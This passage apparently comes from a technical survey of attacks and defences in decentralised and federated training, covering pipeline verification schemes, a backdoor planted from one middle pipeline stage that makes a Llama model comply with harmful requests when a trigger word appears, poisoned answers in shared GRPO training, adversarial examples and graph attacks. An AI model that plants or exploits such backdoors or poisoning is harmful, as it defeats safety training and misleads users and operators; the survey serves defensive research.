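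Lu and colleagues argue from this logic that the method catches all tampering by a single machine, but they did not measure detection separately. Two neighbouring attackers could defeat it, because the second could process the first one's false output as if it were correct, and the machine after them would find no mismatch.

### Comparing signals with a running average

Repeating every calculation roughly halves the speed of training. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) avoid this by checking whether signals look statistically normal. They assume that each stage has several copies and that fewer than half of the machines at any stage are malicious. Trusted machines called verifiers pass all signals between stages. Honest machines also run the first layer and the last two, because those handle the text and the loss.

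For each stage, the verifiers keep a running average of the activations and another of the gradients:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × average of the current signals

The running average for activations uses a β of 0.9, so the latest step counts for 10%. The verifiers measure how far each machine's signal is from this average in four ways, and flag the machine if any distance is unusual. Suppose the median of recent distances is 0.3 and the middle half lie between 0.2 and 0.4, a range of 0.2. With a multiplier of 1.5, the verifiers allow a distance to be up to 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 above the median, so they flag anything above 0.6. The multiplier adjusts automatically to keep false alarms rare.

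The history matters because attackers' signals distort the current average. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared signals only with the current average, 77% of the machines they flagged as malicious were honest, and training failed.

A false signal can also make honest machines later in the pipeline look malicious. When a verifier flags a machine, it therefore signals later verifiers to ignore deviations in that batch. The verifiers then send back the stored average gradient instead of the real one. The system removes a machine after five violations or one extreme violation, but lowers the count after 100 steps without a violation.

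### How many attackers the verifiers caught

The main experiments trained a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 simulated machines, arranged as 16 stages with eight copies each. Only honest machines took part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. After that, a quarter of the machines at each exposed stage were malicious, but only a quarter of these were active at a time.

Without verification, attackers who sent only zeros as activations raised the loss from 3.82 to 11.76, about the same loss as a model that guesses at random among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens. With SENTINEL, the loss under this attack was 3.81.

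Dolatabadi and colleagues tested more than 75 attack set-ups, most of them the same 24 attacks repeated on three collections of web text. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that were flagged. It reaches 100% only if the verifiers flag every malicious machine and no honest ones.

On one of the collections, F1 was above 90% for 11 of the 12 activation attacks but only five of the 12 gradient attacks. When three of every eight machines were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, F1 was between 87% and 90%. The paper's claim that F1 was consistently above 90% is therefore too strong.

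Four gradient attacks went entirely undetected (an F1 of zero). The worst of them raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, and so perplexity from about 46 to 54, which is far from a collapse but a real loss of quality. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider the harm from undetected attacks negligible, but the attackers can continue indefinitely.

They also present a proof that undetected attackers can push training off course only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. The proof relies on an upper limit on how strongly the distance measures respond to a change in the signal. That limit implies that small changes escape detection, but not that every large change is caught. For example, one of the four measures counts only sign changes, so it would not respond if an attacker doubled every value. The other three may catch such a change, but the proof does not establish that they will.

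In one test, the attackers knew how the verifiers worked and imitated the running average while drifting away from it. SENTINEL caught all of them. But this attack was very destructive without verification, with a loss of about 7.8, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who do less damage to stay hidden.

The experiments also fixed the number of attackers at each stage, which a real system could not do. If a quarter of the volunteers are malicious and the system randomly assigns eight machines to each of 13 exposed stages, the chance that at least one stage has no honest majority is about 79%. Assigning more machines to each stage reduces this risk. A bound that Dolatabadi and colleagues proved implies that 100 machines per stage would give every stage an honest majority with 95% probability, provided that no more than a third of all the machines are malicious.

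Detection was less reliable in some of the larger tests. With 256 machines, the verifiers caught only 26% of the attackers in one activation attack. With a model of 1.2 billion parameters, they missed one kind of attack entirely, and in another test five of every eight machines they flagged were honest. With the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and ran on 176 machines, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers and F1 was 80%, but the loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack.

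Most of these machines were simulated on 8 to 24 graphics processors. In a separate run on 128 rented cloud machines, SENTINEL kept training stable under a mixture of attacks that disrupted unverified training.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

SENTINEL is meant to stop attackers from disrupting training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats it doesn't address. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that an attacker in the middle of a pipeline can plant a backdoor even though they can't choose the training text or read the model's answers.

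Four machines, each holding four layers, fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second machine and wanted the model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared. The attacker knew the original model and which layers each machine held, and prepared the backdoor in advance.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered about 80% of the harmful test requests safely, as judged by another language model. After the attack, this fell to 6% when the trigger was present. The loss on finance conversations hardly changed.

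Ersoy and colleagues then trained the model further to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests, although the safety training erased a simpler version that the attacker had inserted all at once. Safety training therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, at least from this model. Ersoy and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the subject of the training data, but they tested it only on finance.

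The experiments did not test any defence. Repeating the attacker's work on an honest machine should in principle expose the attack, because the altered parameters would give different results. A check against a running average might miss it, since the attacker's signals could stay within the normal range. Each stage had only one machine, so there were no honest copies to dilute the attacker's changes.

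### Learning from other machines' answers

In some forms of reinforcement learning, machines can train together by exchanging only text. The model answers a question several times, a simple program scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a popular version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each machine generates some of the answers, shares them with the others, and trains its own model on all the answers. A malicious participant can influence the other models only through the answers it submits.

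GRPO gives each answer a score relative to the other answers to the same question:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose six of 12 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. Every word in an answer gets that answer's score, so if a correct answer contains an irrelevant phrase, training reinforces the phrase along with the solution.

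Blagoev and colleagues trained four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on mathematics or programming problems. One of the four participants was malicious. They tried two defences. In the first, each machine checks that its own copy of the model ranks every word in an incoming answer among its 50 most likely choices. In the second, a separate model with 14 billion parameters judges whether the answer is correct and free of irrelevant material.

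| Attacker's aim | Effect on the honest participants' models | With the probability check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Load an outside code library | Just over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Teach that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% | Not stopped | Worked until about round 50, then faded |
| Make answers needlessly long | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

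The probability check misses the false sum because "5" is among the model's 50 most likely continuations. The long answers were correct and came from the trained model, so neither defence had much basis for rejecting them. A limit on length would help, but it would also cut off legitimate answers to hard questions.

The judge accepted only 2% of answers containing the false sum and 4% of those with the inserted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the correct solutions from a standard set of school mathematics problems. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the correct solutions, but also 37% of the answers with the inserted phrase. The check failed completely when the model being trained judged incoming answers itself, because it learned to accept everything.

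None of the attackers tried to evade these defences. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add text that persuades the judge to approve an answer, much like a jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues' experience with other language model defences gives good reason to expect this would work.

The attacks' success also depends on how the machines divide the questions. When every machine answered the same questions, the phrase attack failed at very low malicious shares, because honest answers competed with the malicious ones. When machines chose their own questions, the attacker supplied all the answers to some of them, and the false-sum attack lost little strength as the malicious share fell.

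### Checking the computation itself

Another way to protect training is to verify that each machine did its assigned work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the same job to at least two machines and calls in a referee only if the results differ. The referee can be a weak computer because it doesn't repeat the whole job.

Suppose two machines report different results after 8,000 training steps. Each divides its run into 20 parts of 400 steps and sends the referee a short digital fingerprint of the model after each part. The referee finds the first part where the fingerprints differ, and the machines rerun it in 20 parts of 20 steps. One more round identifies a single step. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where the machines' results differ, and calculates only that operation.

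If at least one machine is honest, the referee accepts the correct result. If all of them are dishonest and submit the same false result, no dispute arises. Honest machines must also produce exactly the same numbers, but different graphics processors often don't, because they add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that enforces the same order. It added about 60% to the computing time for a Llama model with one billion parameters, so two machines together would do about 3.2 times the ordinary work.

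Exact reproduction could also stop the attacks on shared answers. If everyone knows the model and the random numbers that a machine must use, that machine can submit only one valid answer to each question, so an attacker could not edit an answer or pick the longest of many. Blagoev and colleagues proposed this but did not build it.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way to check, with less computation, that a machine used the agreed model to generate text. The machine supplies a compact record of its calculations. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. It does not verify training steps, so it cannot replace the other checks in a pipeline.

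The table compares what these defences need and what they cost.

| Defence | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated layers (Lu and colleagues) | Trusted first and last machines and a trusted server; no cooperating neighbours | About half the training speed |
| Running averages (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | Trusted verifiers; honest first and last layers; an honest start; an honest majority at each stage | About $0.15 an hour per verifier, compared with $1.21 for a training machine |
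| Referee (Arun and colleagues) | One honest machine; known data and program; exact reproducibility | At least twice the computation, plus about 60% |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | No honest machine | At least 10,000 times the computation |
| Probability check (Blagoev and colleagues) | The same model on every machine | One extra pass over each answer |
| Judge model (Blagoev and colleagues) | A model that understands the task | A 14-billion-parameter model run on every answer, and some good answers lost |
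| Record of text generation (*TOPLOC*) | An agreed model | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and a check that takes less time than generating the text |

The pipeline defence with the lowest overhead also relies most on trusted machines. That may suit a company that rents out its coordination service, but it fits poorly with a network that nobody controls. Using a referee requires much less trust, but it means doing all the work twice, and a project that turned to volunteers because it was short of computing power may not have enough for that.

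### Small models and short pipelines

The 4-billion-parameter model in the SENTINEL experiments was trained on about half a billion tokens, or one for every eight parameters, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter. Longer training gives undetected attackers more time to do damage and may change how much the signals from honest machines vary. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model for longer, running 30,000 steps, or about five tokens per parameter. It did nearly as well as a model trained without attackers, but only one attacker was active at a time.

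In the backdoor experiment, the attacker controlled a quarter of the model's layers. In a pipeline of 100 machines, one attacker would control about 1% of the layers, and it is unclear whether that would be enough to plant the same behaviour. A longer pipeline also has more places where an attacker could join, and a false signal passes through more machines before it reaches the end.

Experiments on small models may overstate the danger of attacks on shared answers, because small models produce fewer correct answers. If three of 12 answers to a question are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7, but if nine are correct, each scores about +0.6, so a malicious answer has about a third of the influence. Most of the attacks took longer to work on models with 3 billion parameters, but the attack that lengthened answers was more successful on them, possibly because larger models can produce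 longer chains of reasoning.

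## Experiments with adversarial inputs to models trained across devices

An attacker can join the training, follow every rule, and then attack the finished model with adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs). Aggregation rules and verification have nothing to detect during training.

### Attacks by participants

In federated averaging, every device receives the same model. A participant can therefore calculate which change to an input does the most damage to their own copy, then send the altered input to someone else. For example, a person who helped to train a spam filter could adjust a message until their own filter lets it through. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) measured how well this kind of attack works in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*.

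Kim and colleagues simulated 40 devices with different mixes of data. The devices trained one shared model by federated averaging, separate models on their own, or personalised models with FedEM. FedEM assumes that each device's data is a mixture of a few underlying types. The devices jointly train one component model for each type, three in these experiments, and each device combines the components in proportions that suit its own data.

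Every device then attacked all the others. Kim and colleagues also simulated an outside attacker who used a substitute model trained by federated averaging from a different random start. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that the victims' models classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | Participant's attack | Outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
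| Personalised models | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Models trained alone | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The shared model failed completely against participants and almost completely against the outsider. The outsider was at a greater disadvantage on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the model scored 0.00 against participants and 0.13 against the outsider.

Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Devices that share more of their training get a more accurate model, but an attacker's copy of the model is also closer to the victim's. Personalised models fall between the two extremes.

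The models trained alone misclassified 62% of unaltered images, so their scores are weak evidence of robustness. Separate training made attacks harder to transfer, but in a test on news articles, a participant's attack still reduced the accuracy of models trained alone from 0.79 on unaltered inputs to 0.23.

In vertical federated learning, participants hold different information about the same people, and each supplies part of every input. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes work by Pang and colleagues in which one participant attacks by crafting its part to dominate the joint prediction.

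### Attackers who cannot read the model

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) concluded that federated models can be harder to attack than centrally trained ones. Their attackers also take part honestly in the training but never see the model's parameters, so they have to train a substitute model on their own data and hope that their adversarial examples transfer to the real one. Li and colleagues argue that hiding the parameters is realistic for apps such as Google's keyboard, which could encrypt or seal off the training on each phone.

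To compare the two kinds of training, Li and colleagues trained both models to about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with adversarial examples built on a substitute model. The table shows each model's accuracy under attack.

| Substitute | Centrally trained target | Federated target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained centrally | 7.41% | 24.28% |
| Trained by federated averaging | 2.01% | 0.15% |

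The federated model was more robust than the central one when the attacker's substitute was trained centrally, but less robust when the substitute was also federated. This resolves most of the apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues, whose outside attacker used a federated substitute and reduced the shared model to 0.02. The federated model's advantage seems to come from a mismatch between the attacker's training method and the victim's, which an attacker can correct.

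Li and colleagues also tested how much data an attacker needs. They measured the transfer rate, which is the share of examples fooling the substitute that also fool the target, counting only images that both models originally classified correctly. With data from 20 of 100 devices, the rate was about 90%. With data from one device it was about 3%, but it rose to 36% when the attacker started from a model pretrained on other photographs and added altered copies of the training images. With the same techniques and data from seven to ten devices, the rate was more than 80%. Similar data that had not been used in the training worked less well, so joining the training helps an attacker even if the parameters stay hidden.

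In further experiments, transfer rates fell when more devices took part or when the server averaged more updates in each round. Greater differences between devices' data usually lowered the rates too, although two measures of these differences had no significant effect on the smaller of two networks. Most of these tests used a centrally trained substitute, so they probably measured the mismatch again.

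Li and colleagues also prove that, for a simple quadratic model, the guaranteed minimum transfer is lower for a federated target than for a central one. The actual transfer could still be the same or higher.

Which study applies depends on who runs the software. A hospital that trains a model with other hospitals can normally read the parameters it receives, as Kim and colleagues assume, but a phone user would have to break into the app to read them. If attackers do obtain the parameters, federated training offers little protection by itself. In Li and colleagues' tests with full access, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.05% for the federated model and 0.01% for the centrally trained one. On a set of photographs in 200 classes, where attackers could change each pixel only a quarter as much, the federated model kept 13% accuracy and the centrally trained one 4%.

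### When the attacker's data resembles the victim's

If devices adapt the shared model to their own data, the attacker's copy no longer matches the victim's exactly. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, analysed this case for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises devices for moving far from the shared model. Their proof bounds how differently an adversarial example affects the two models:

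difference in loss ≤ K × D

Here D measures how much the attacker's and victim's class distributions differ, and K depends on the training settings and the size of the gradients. Both devices start each round from the same model, so training on similar data changes their copies in similar ways. An example that causes a large loss on the attacker's model then also causes a large loss on the victim's.

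The proof uses only the proportions of each class, so it treats one device's pictures of cats as interchangeable with another's. It also gives only an upper limit, which guarantees that an attack transfers when the data are similar, but not that it fails when they differ.

Xiong and colleagues found that the losses differed more when the class mixes differed more, with correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. Yet attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended models below 1% in every setting they report, even when devices held very different data. The personalised models of Kim and colleagues did somewhat better, perhaps because FedEM lets models differ more than FedProx does. Xiong and colleagues also used stronger attacks, with 100 steps instead of ten.

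### Training on attacked inputs

Devices can use adversarial training, the standard defence for ordinary models, without sharing their data. In *SAFE* (2026), a system for interpreting brain signals, each device creates adversarial examples from its own data, trains on them and sends its parameters to the server for averaging.

*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), the first study of federated adversarial training, divided standard datasets equally among 51 devices, all of which took part in every round. Accuracy under attack was lower than with central adversarial training, falling from 92.8% to 90.9% on MNIST, from 38.6% to 35.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 80.4% to 69.4% on pictures of clothing.

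Whether central or federated training gives higher accuracy under attack can depend on the dataset. When Li and colleagues fully trained both kinds of model on CIFAR-10, the central one was more accurate on unaltered images (89% against 81%) and under attack (46% against 39%). On the photographs in 200 classes, both were about 55% accurate on unaltered images, but the federated model was more accurate under attack (41% against 33%).

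Adversarial training protects a shared model much better against outsiders than against participants, who receive the trained model and can use it to build new attacks. Kim and colleagues therefore combined adversarial training with personalised models in a method called pFedDef. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Adversarial training | Unaltered images | Participant's attack | Outsider's attack |
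|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Personalised models (pFedDef) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Models trained alone | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Kim and colleagues report that personalisation raised robustness by 60% in relative terms, from 0.30 to 0.48, or 18 percentage points. It also lowered the score on unaltered images by 14 points and the score against the outsider by 15 points. The trade-off was better on CelebA, where the score against participants rose from 0.18 to 0.35 with no loss on unaltered images, although the score against the outsider fell from 0.69 to 0.61.

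FedEM personalises each device's model by varying the proportions in which it combines shared component models. The server returns all the components to every device, so an attacker lacks only the victim's proportions. Kim and colleagues tested pFedDef against up to three cooperating attackers who averaged their changes to an input, and it withstood them. A stronger test would search for one change that fools all three components at once.

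A simpler form of personalisation achieved similar robustness. Devices first trained a shared model adversarially, then each trained its copy further on its own data. Too much of this extra training reduced accuracy on unaltered images, because the models overfitted.

### Different data and weak hardware

Adversarial training is less effective when devices hold different data. For one network on CIFAR-10, Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was between 78% and 84% when the devices' data were similar, but between 45% and 49% when the data differed. Accuracy on unaltered images fell much less, from 94% to 86%. Their defence adds a filter that learns to weaken the parts of an image that attacks exploit most. When the data differed, it raised accuracy under attack by about five points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than three.

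Adversarial training can be hard to get working on more realistic data. Zizzo and colleagues tried a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,500 people, with three devices taking part in each round. Training failed when half or all of the examples were adversarial. Central training also failed, so differences between devices' data were probably not the main cause. Federated training succeeded when 10% of examples were adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that, reaching 34% accuracy under attack and 72% without one. Central adversarial training, which also needed a lower percentage at first, reached 37% and 82%, and the undefended federated model scored 0% and 83%. A more thorough attack lowered the accuracy of all the adversarially trained models on this dataset by a further 10 to 20%, so the 34% figure overstates the federated model's robustness.

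*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reduces the differences between devices' data by giving each device part of a shared dataset in which all classes are equally common. Like FLTrust, this requires someone to collect suitable data centrally.

Adversarial training also takes more computation than many phones can easily provide. A ten-step attack adds ten passes through the model to each training step, for about 11 times the usual work. *SAFE* uses a one-step attack, which only doubles the work, but training against weaker attacks generally produces a less robust model.

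Memory is another constraint, because a model needs more capacity to be both accurate and robust. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a small network with one that needed five times as much memory. On CIFAR-10, the larger network raised accuracy from 67% to 80% on unaltered images, but only from 54% to 57% under attack. On a dataset with 256 classes, it raised accuracy from 26% to 47% on unaltered images and from 13% to 20% under attack.

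Almost all of this benefit disappeared when each device trained only part of the large network. Tang and colleagues instead divide the network into modules and train them one after another, limiting how much a disturbance can grow as it passes from one module to the next. They report nearly the same accuracy and robustness as training the whole network, with 80% less memory and up to 10.8 times the speed.

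Devices can train a small set of parameters added to a large pretrained model. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lorica* on an image model with 292 million parameters before extending it to many devices. Training 1.15 million added parameters took 31% less time and 71% less memory than training the whole model, with about the same robustness. In the federated version, devices share the added parameters but keep the final classification layer private. However, an attacker can often download the original pretrained model and use it to build adversarial examples.

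### Adversarial training without a server

Devices can combine adversarial training with schemes in which neighbours average their models without a central server. In *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) tested two such methods with 25 devices on CIFAR-10. Under attack, models trained with these methods misclassified 58% and 61% of images, compared with 70% for a centrally trained model and 84% for models that devices trained alone.

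Cao and colleagues suggest that averaging between neighbours leads to flatter minima, which are parameter settings where small changes barely affect the loss. Models at flat minima often do better on new data, and plots of the loss around the trained models support this explanation. But the central model classified only about 30% of images correctly under attack, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had achieved at about the same limit per pixel, so some of the advantage may come from a weak baseline. A later analysis, *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025), bounds the error on new data of models trained this way for any pattern of links, but only for convex losses, which excludes neural networks. All the devices in Cao and colleagues' experiments were honest.

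### Participants who sabotage the defence

Malicious participants can undo adversarial training while leaving ordinary accuracy almost intact, so an operator who monitors only ordinary accuracy could easily miss the damage. Zizzo and colleagues made 24 of 51 devices malicious and used the attack from *A Little Is Enough* against a model trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99% to 94%, but accuracy on adversarial images fell from 93% to at most 46%, and soon dropped further. Bulyan kept 79% accuracy on adversarial images when tested with 12 malicious devices.

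Their attack on Krum also made the model appear robust in the standard test, which uses the model's gradient to find the most damaging change to an input. The attackers trained a model whose scores for different classes were so far apart that the gradient almost vanished, so the test could not use it to find damaging changes. Because Krum selects a single update, it could adopt the attackers' version. The model appeared to classify 82% of attacked images correctly, the same as without sabotage. When Zizzo and colleagues rescaled the scores before calculating the gradient, they found that the true figure was 0.29%.

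The median can fail in the same way if attackers happen to control most of the devices in a round. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, simulated 500 devices, 35% of them malicious, and chose five at random in each round. In nearly a quarter of rounds, at least three of the five would be malicious, so the attackers could get a majority just by waiting.

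The defence uses robustness certificates, which do not depend on following a gradient. On MNIST, the sabotaged model scored 95% in the standard test, compared with 92% for an honest one. Yet with a smaller limit on the change to each pixel, the server could certify 91% of the honest model's predictions and none of the sabotaged model's. The server skips any round that produces such a drop in certified predictions.

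Zizzo and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly which images the server would check and trained the model to pass on those images alone. On CIFAR-10, this attack did not produce a working model. They report that the defence can preserve robustness even against such attackers, but the server must hold clean data. Certification is also slow, so they checked only 100 CIFAR-10 images.

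## Experiments with altered and injected nodes in graph neural networks

A link between two graph nodes either exists or does not, so an attacker cannot change it slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel. An attacker who changes links has to pick a few changes from a huge number of candidates. The citation network PubMed, for example, has 19,717 papers and about 44,000 links, but an attacker could link or unlink any of about 194 million pairs of papers. In 2018 and 2019, researchers developed several ways to choose which links to add or remove.

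### Early attacks on links and features

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* introduced Nettack in 2018. The attacker chooses one target node, such as a particular paper, and tries to make the model misclassify it. The attacker can make a fixed number of changes, each of which adds a link, removes a link, or switches a feature on or off. Nettack estimates the effect of each possible change using a simplified, linear version of the GNN, which is much faster than testing every change on the real model.

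Nobody can check a large graph by eye, so limiting an attack to a few changes does not guarantee that they look normal. In many real networks, most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. Nettack makes only changes that preserve this pattern, according to a statistical test. The changes must also be consistent with which features tend to occur together. Even with these restrictions, and with the model retrained on the altered graph, a few changes significantly reduced accuracy on the target nodes. The altered graphs also caused errors in other kinds of model, and the attack still worked when the attacker knew only part of the graph.

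In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own links or features. In an influencer attack, the attacker changes only other graph nodes, for example by hijacking accounts linked to the target. Influencer attacks tend to need more changes because each change usually has less effect on the target. For example, a model might have two layers, each of which replaces a node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours'. The target and all the nodes around it have the value +1 and three neighbours each, while a distant part of the graph is built the same way but has the value −1. The target's final value is 0.6 if the attacker links it to a node in the distant part, and 0.9 if the attacker links one of its neighbours to that node instead, so the indirect link has a quarter of the effect.

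Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, considered only changes to links. Their motivating example was a lender whose model gives higher ratings to people with creditworthy contacts, so a criminal could improve their rating by befriending creditworthy people online. They required the attacker to make few changes and to add links only between nodes that were already close together in the graph, because befriending someone with no friends in common looks suspicious.

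The main attack needs only the target model's predicted labels. The attacker therefore doesn't have to train a substitute model, which requires labelled data that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes as not always practical to get. Instead, a second model learns by trial and error which links to add or delete. It receives a reward of 1 if the target model ends up wrong and −1 if it ends up right. It chooses one end of each link first and then the other, so in a network of 1,000 nodes it compares about 2,000 options instead of about 500,000 pairs.

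Dai and colleagues found that GNNs were vulnerable when classifying both single nodes and whole graphs. But random changes sometimes worked well too, and *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes the errors from random rewiring as substantial. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack's changes are well chosen, unless researchers compare it with the rate for random changes.

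*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) introduced Metattack, a poisoning attack that aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph. Every change to the training graph also changes the parameters that training produces, so the attacker must solve one optimisation problem inside another. Metattack treats the graph as a tunable setting of the training process. It traces how each possible link affects the final loss through the training steps, then changes the links with the largest effect.

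A small number of these changes could make a GNN less accurate than a model that ignores links. The altered links had slightly different statistics from ordinary ones, but the paper did not establish why they were so harmful.

### Fake accounts

These attacks assume that an attacker can edit links between existing nodes. On a social network, an attacker normally can't make two other users become friends or stop being friends. Creating new accounts is much easier. Sun and colleagues therefore argued in 2020 that injecting forged accounts is more realistic than editing existing links, according to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*.

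In a node injection attack, the attacker can't change anyone else's profile or links but fully controls the new accounts they add. As Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) explain in *Attack by Unlearning*, the attacker writes the profile, which sets the features, and follows other users, which creates links. If the platform uses what people say about themselves as training labels, the attacker also chooses the label. The main constraint is that a new account with many links may trigger a fraud detector.

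In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues injected fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph's existing nodes and allowed each fake up to five links. On PubMed, that means about 986 fake nodes with up to 4,930 links in total, or 11% of the number of links already in the graph.

TDGIA, an existing injection attack run for comparison with a newly proposed one, reduced accuracy from 85% to 75% on Cora, but only from 83% to 82% on PubMed. In a second set-up with different training settings, it reduced accuracy much more, from 82% to 53% on Cora and from 81% to 61% on PubMed. The effect of the same attack can therefore depend heavily on training settings. Two backdoor attacks barely changed accuracy, as expected when their triggers are absent.

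### Attacks on large graphs

An attack that considers every possible link quickly runs out of memory. The arXiv citation graph that researchers often use as a large test has 169,343 papers and about 14.3 billion possible pairs, so storing one four-byte number per pair would take 57 gigabytes.

Geisler and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 with an attack called PR-BCD, which Gosch and colleagues describe and extend. It works in rounds:

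1. The attacker picks a random set of possible links and ignores all the others.
2. Each candidate gets a strength between 0 and 1. The attacker uses the model's gradient to raise the strength of changes that would increase the loss.
3. The attacker scales the strengths back so that their total stays within the budget.
4. The attacker drops the weakest candidates, replaces them with new random ones and begins the next round.

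After the last round, the attacker uses the strengths as probabilities to decide which links to change. Memory use depends on the number of candidates in a round, so it no longer grows with the square of the number of nodes.

The PR-BCD attack limits only the total number of changed links. When Gosch and colleagues examined its successes on Cora-ML, they found many graph nodes where it had altered more links than the node originally had. Such a node may now belong in a different class, in which case the model has not made a mistake. Their version, LR-BCD, therefore also limits the changes at each node to half its original number of links, rounded down.

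This is a tight limit on Cora-ML, where most graph nodes have fewer than three links and so can have at most one changed. With a budget of 25% of the attacked nodes' links, LR-BCD still reduced the accuracy of a standard GNN from 82.5% to 48.5%. Without the per-node limit, accuracy fell to 38.0%. Allowing unrealistic rewiring therefore exaggerates the vulnerability of these models, but they are vulnerable even without it.

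### Removing suspicious links

Attacks on links tend to leave a pattern. In a citation network, where papers mostly cite related papers, attackers mostly add links between unrelated ones. A defender can compare the features of each pair of linked nodes and remove the link if they have too little in common.

One common measure divides the number of words that two papers share by the number of distinct words across both. Two papers with 30 distinct words each that share 15 of them score 15/45, or 0.33. If they share only one word, they score 1/59, or 0.02. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would keep the first link and remove the second.

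The second link could be a genuine citation between distant fields. In *TopFeaRe*, Fan, Chen and colleagues object that most filters rely on a threshold or percentage that someone must choose in advance with little guidance. A strict filter removes useful links, and a lenient one leaves malicious links in place.

The pattern also depends on the network. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GJDNet* that attacks instead add links between similar nodes in graphs where linked nodes usually differ. In a network of buyers and sellers, for instance, a filter that removes links between dissimilar nodes would delete the genuine sales and keep the links the attacker added. A defender therefore has to know what normal links look like in a network before filtering it.

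### Robust averaging and adversarial training

Another defence keeps the links but changes how the model combines neighbours' values, much as a server can replace the plain average of device updates with a median. Soft Median (Geisler et al., 2021) is a weighted average that gives less weight to neighbours whose values are far from the median.

Adversarial training is another defense. Gosch and colleagues had found a flaw in earlier transductive tests, so they repeated the experiments with test nodes that the models had never seen. They used adaptive attacks that follow the gradient of the defended model.

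They also suspected that earlier models had been too rigid to benefit from adversarial training. A standard GNN called a graph convolutional network (GCN) mixes each graph node with its neighbours according to a fixed formula. GPRGNN, a more flexible model, first processes each graph node's features separately and then combines the results over different distances:

output = γ₀ × own result + γ₁ × result averaged over one step + γ₂ × result averaged over two steps + …

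Training sets the weights γ. If links close to a graph node are unreliable, the model can reduce their weight and rely more on the node's own features or on the wider neighbourhood.

The table shows accuracy on CiteSeer under LR-BCD.

| Model | No attack | 10% of links changed | 25% of links changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0% | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Soft Median | 72.9% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
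| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2% | 58.9% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7% | 70.4% | 70.1% |

Combining the flexible model with adversarial training nearly eliminated the damage, while either alone helped little. Adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's accuracy on the unaltered graph by only half a percentage point. The share of correct predictions that randomized smoothing could certify against three added links also rose, from 1.7% for the GCN to 69.1%.

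The combination also worked on other networks, though less completely on some. WikiCS consists of Wikipedia pages about computer science, and Squirrel is a network in which linked pages often belong to different classes. The table compares the ordinary GCN with the adversarially trained GPRGNN when LR-BCD changes 25% of the links.

| Dataset | GCN, no attack | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, no attack | GPRGNN, attacked |
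|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 48.5% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 52.8% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
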